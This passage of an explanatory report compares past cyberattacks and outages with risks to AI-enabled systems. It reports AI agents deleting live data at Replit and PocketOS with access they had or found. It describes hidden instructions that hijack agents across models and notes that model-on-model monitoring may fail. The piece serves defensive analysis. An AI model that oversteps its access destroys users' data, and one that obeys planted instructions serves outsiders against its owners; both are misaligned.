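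Colonial's decision also shows that an attack can stop operations it never reached. Staff halted the pipeline because they did not know how far the attackers had got, and they could restart it once they knew. An organisation that suspects somebody is steering its AI agent must also decide whether to shut it down, but may need much longer to become confident enough to switch it back on.

Maersk's cargo volume fell by only 20% because employees handled the rest by hand, some of them using WhatsApp and Post-it notes. TNT Express, a delivery company owned by FedEx, was still using manual processes six weeks after the attack. Both companies still had people who knew how to do the work, but a company that relies on AI agents may not.

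### How far one failure reaches

Maersk's chief executive said NotPetya had hit about 7,000 companies. No attack on AI-enabled systems has caused damage on anything like that scale. But the way problems spread is similar, through software that many organisations trusted and updated routinely, such as M.E.Doc, CrowdStrike and LiteLLM. The precautions from earlier incidents also apply to AI-enabled systems. After its outage, CrowdStrike promised to send future settings to a small group of computers first and to let customers choose when to receive them. Customers could already delay new versions of the program, but not new settings.

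AI could eventually let a failure spread past the technical limits that contained earlier incidents. CrowdStrike's file did not affect Mac or Linux computers, and NotPetya relied on a flaw in Windows. Instructions written in English are less tied to one product, and Dziemian and colleagues found that they often work on several companies' models. However, an instruction in an email cannot copy itself, so to spread as NotPetya did, it would need AI agents that both follow it and pass it on. No one has reported such an outbreak outside a laboratory.

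NotPetya caused losses for its victims' customers, and an attack on AI systems could also harm organisations that use no AI. If a warehouse's AI agents stop working, a shop that uses no AI may have nothing to sell, and it will suffer most if no other warehouse stocks the same goods.

### Attack or accident?

NotPetya was clearly an attack, although it looked like ordinary ransomware, which hid its purpose for a while. With an AI agent, it can be hard to tell whether an attack happened at all, because a mistake and a hidden instruction can both lead the agent to send the same command with the same credential.

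The cause of an outage can be hard to identify in ordinary systems too. After the American outages of November 2026, most experts blamed interconnected systems and upgrades to ageing technology but allowed that cyberattacks and AI might have contributed, according to International Business Times' *Cyber Experts Mostly Blame Interconnected Systems and AI 'Patching' For Outages* (2026). AI makes this uncertainty worse, because without a log of what the agent had read, the organisation itself may be unable to determine the cause.

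### The model as an insider

Nadella proposed in October 2026 that companies treat AI models as *insider risks*, the security term for employees and others who could do harm with their legitimate access. He argues that any capable actor with access to important systems can make a mistake or fall under someone else's control. He does not claim that models are malicious.

The comparison with insider risk fits the Replit and PocketOS deletions well. Nobody broke in, and in both cases the agent had, or could find, enough access to destroy the data. Companies have long managed this problem in people by giving each employee an identity, limiting what that person may do and keeping a log. Neely (2026), in *Treat your AI models as insider risk*, points out that a brilliant analyst does not automatically get the right to sign for the company's treasury account. Yet many companies switch on an agent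 without separately deciding what it should be allowed to do.

Nadella wants the controls to be outside the model, citing a security principle from the 1970s that a program must not be able to bypass whatever enforces its permissions. He also wants every important action to leave evidence that the model cannot alter, and an authorised person to be able to stop a model mid-task. This advice is consistent with the AI cases, though Microsoft sells both AI models and products for controlling them.

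Several of the reasons companies trust their staff apply less well to AI agents. Fear of dismissal or prison may deter an employee from stealing, but an agent has no job to lose. A criminal usually has to spend time bribing or threatening an employee to recruit them, and the employee may report it. With an agent, an attacker can use a hidden instruction to take control within one conversation, and the agent may never mention it.

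Employees also differ from one another. Banks often require two people to approve a large payment because a thief would have to corrupt both. If two copies of the same model check each other, one message may fool both. Nadella recommends using different models for this reason, and warns that using one model to monitor another can leave a company with "nested black boxes". Different models help, but some attacks work on more than one model, so a second model's approval adds less protection than a second person's would.

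In other ways a model is easier to manage than an employee. The shop can copy its agent, send the copy 10,000 suspicious emails overnight and count how many of the attacks succeed. It can record everything the agent reads without invading anyone's privacy. It can also assume from the start that the agent is compromised, as Nadella advises, whereas few employees would accept being treated that way.

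Stopping a model mid-task disrupts operations in a way that people tend to overlook when they compare the model to a human insider. A bank can suspend one clerk while the others keep working, but a shop that suspends its only AI refund agent stops giving refunds.

### The view that little is new

Some security officials think AI has changed much less than these comparisons imply. On 24 November 2026, Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) reported "a marked rise" since September in AI-assisted attacks (Martin, 2026, *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks*). But the NCSC said that attackers had exploited no new weaknesses, and that the tools gave them no ability a typical attacker lacked. It thought good security practice could prevent nearly all the attacks it had seen.

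Much of the evidence from the AI cases supports this view, because it involves weaknesses that a competent security auditor could have objected to ten years ago. LiteLLM's maintainers forgot to cancel a leaked key in 2026, much as Colonial left an old remote-access profile active in 2021. Excess access made the incidents at Hugging Face and PocketOS worse, and Replit kept test and live data in one database.

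Separating systems has also limited damage before. NotPetya cost the advertising company WPP about $15 million, less than the $300 million it cost Maersk, partly because WPP had never fully connected its systems to one another. The comparison is imperfect because the companies are in different businesses, but limiting an AI agent's credentials to the systems it needs applies the same principle.

However, the centre's November statement was about attackers who use AI, not about how well good practice protects AI-enabled systems. The centre also published David C's argument that prompt injection may never have a complete fix. The two positions are compatible. Cancelling old keys and restricting accounts will stop many attacks on a company's agents and limit the damage from others, but the agents can still follow an outsider's instructions.

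Nearly all the attacks the centre had seen are also ones that criminals currently find worthwhile, and criminals could switch to others if stolen passwords become harder to use.

### Faster attacks and overworked responders

Attackers' use of AI has sped up attacks more than it has changed their methods. In *The impact of AI on cyber threat* (2026), the NCSC judges that AI is unlikely to change what attackers want but highly likely to increase their speed, efficiency and scale. The centre says a forgotten key that might once have gone unnoticed for years can now be found in minutes. Neely writes that Google's Threat Intelligence Group recently described an AI agent that read security patches, worked out how to exploit the flaws they fixed and broke into a server, all without human direction. A company that takes a month to install a patch is exposed to such attacks during that time.

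AI also helps the people who fix flaws to find them. Richard Horne, the NCSC's chief executive, said the Linux kernel project, which maintains the core of a widely used operating system, had fixed more than a thousand flaws in a month (Martin, 2026, *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief*). The Record reported that Ollie Whitehouse, the centre's technical chief, has told organisations to prepare for a "patch wave", a rush of updates that they will have to install quickly. Installing updates in a hurry is also risky, because a faulty update can disable computers, as CrowdStrike's file did.

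When Horne spoke on 3 November, experts had not yet seen attackers exploit flaws as fast as they were being discovered. Three weeks later the centre reported the marked rise. Both statements can be true, because many of the attacks the centre described relied on forgotten keys and unprotected systems rather than newly discovered flaws. In early December it went further and published *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response* (2026). Attackers can become much more capable without new methods if they can try existing ones on many more targets in less time.

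AI attack tools are fast, but the centre finds current ones noisy and easy to detect. It expects that later ones may be quieter. Detection helps only if someone responds, and professional responders are short of time.

Reuters surveyed 16 cybersecurity, technology and insurance companies, and most reported a sharp increase in incidents in October 2026. Many put the increase at between 30% and 100%, according to International Business Times' *AI-Powered Cyberattacks Are Overwhelming Security Firms, Leaving Hacking Victims Without Help* (2026). The chief executive of Sygnia, an Israeli company that helps hacking victims, said that on 29 October it turned away as many victims as it had between January and June.

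The survey is small, and some of the companies sell help against such attacks. They also measured the increase from different starting points, some from October 2025 and others from earlier months of 2026. Sygnia's comparison may involve only a handful of victims. Still, the British centre's report also suggests an increase, and a company is unlikely to invent a claim that it turned customers away.

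This evidence covers attacks on computer systems of every kind, with no count of attacks on AI. It is still relevant to organisations that depend on AI, because they would call the same companies for help. If an attacker emptied the kitchenware shop's orders table in a month like October, the shop might find nobody free to investigate. It would then have to work out for itself what its agent had read, from whatever logs it had kept.
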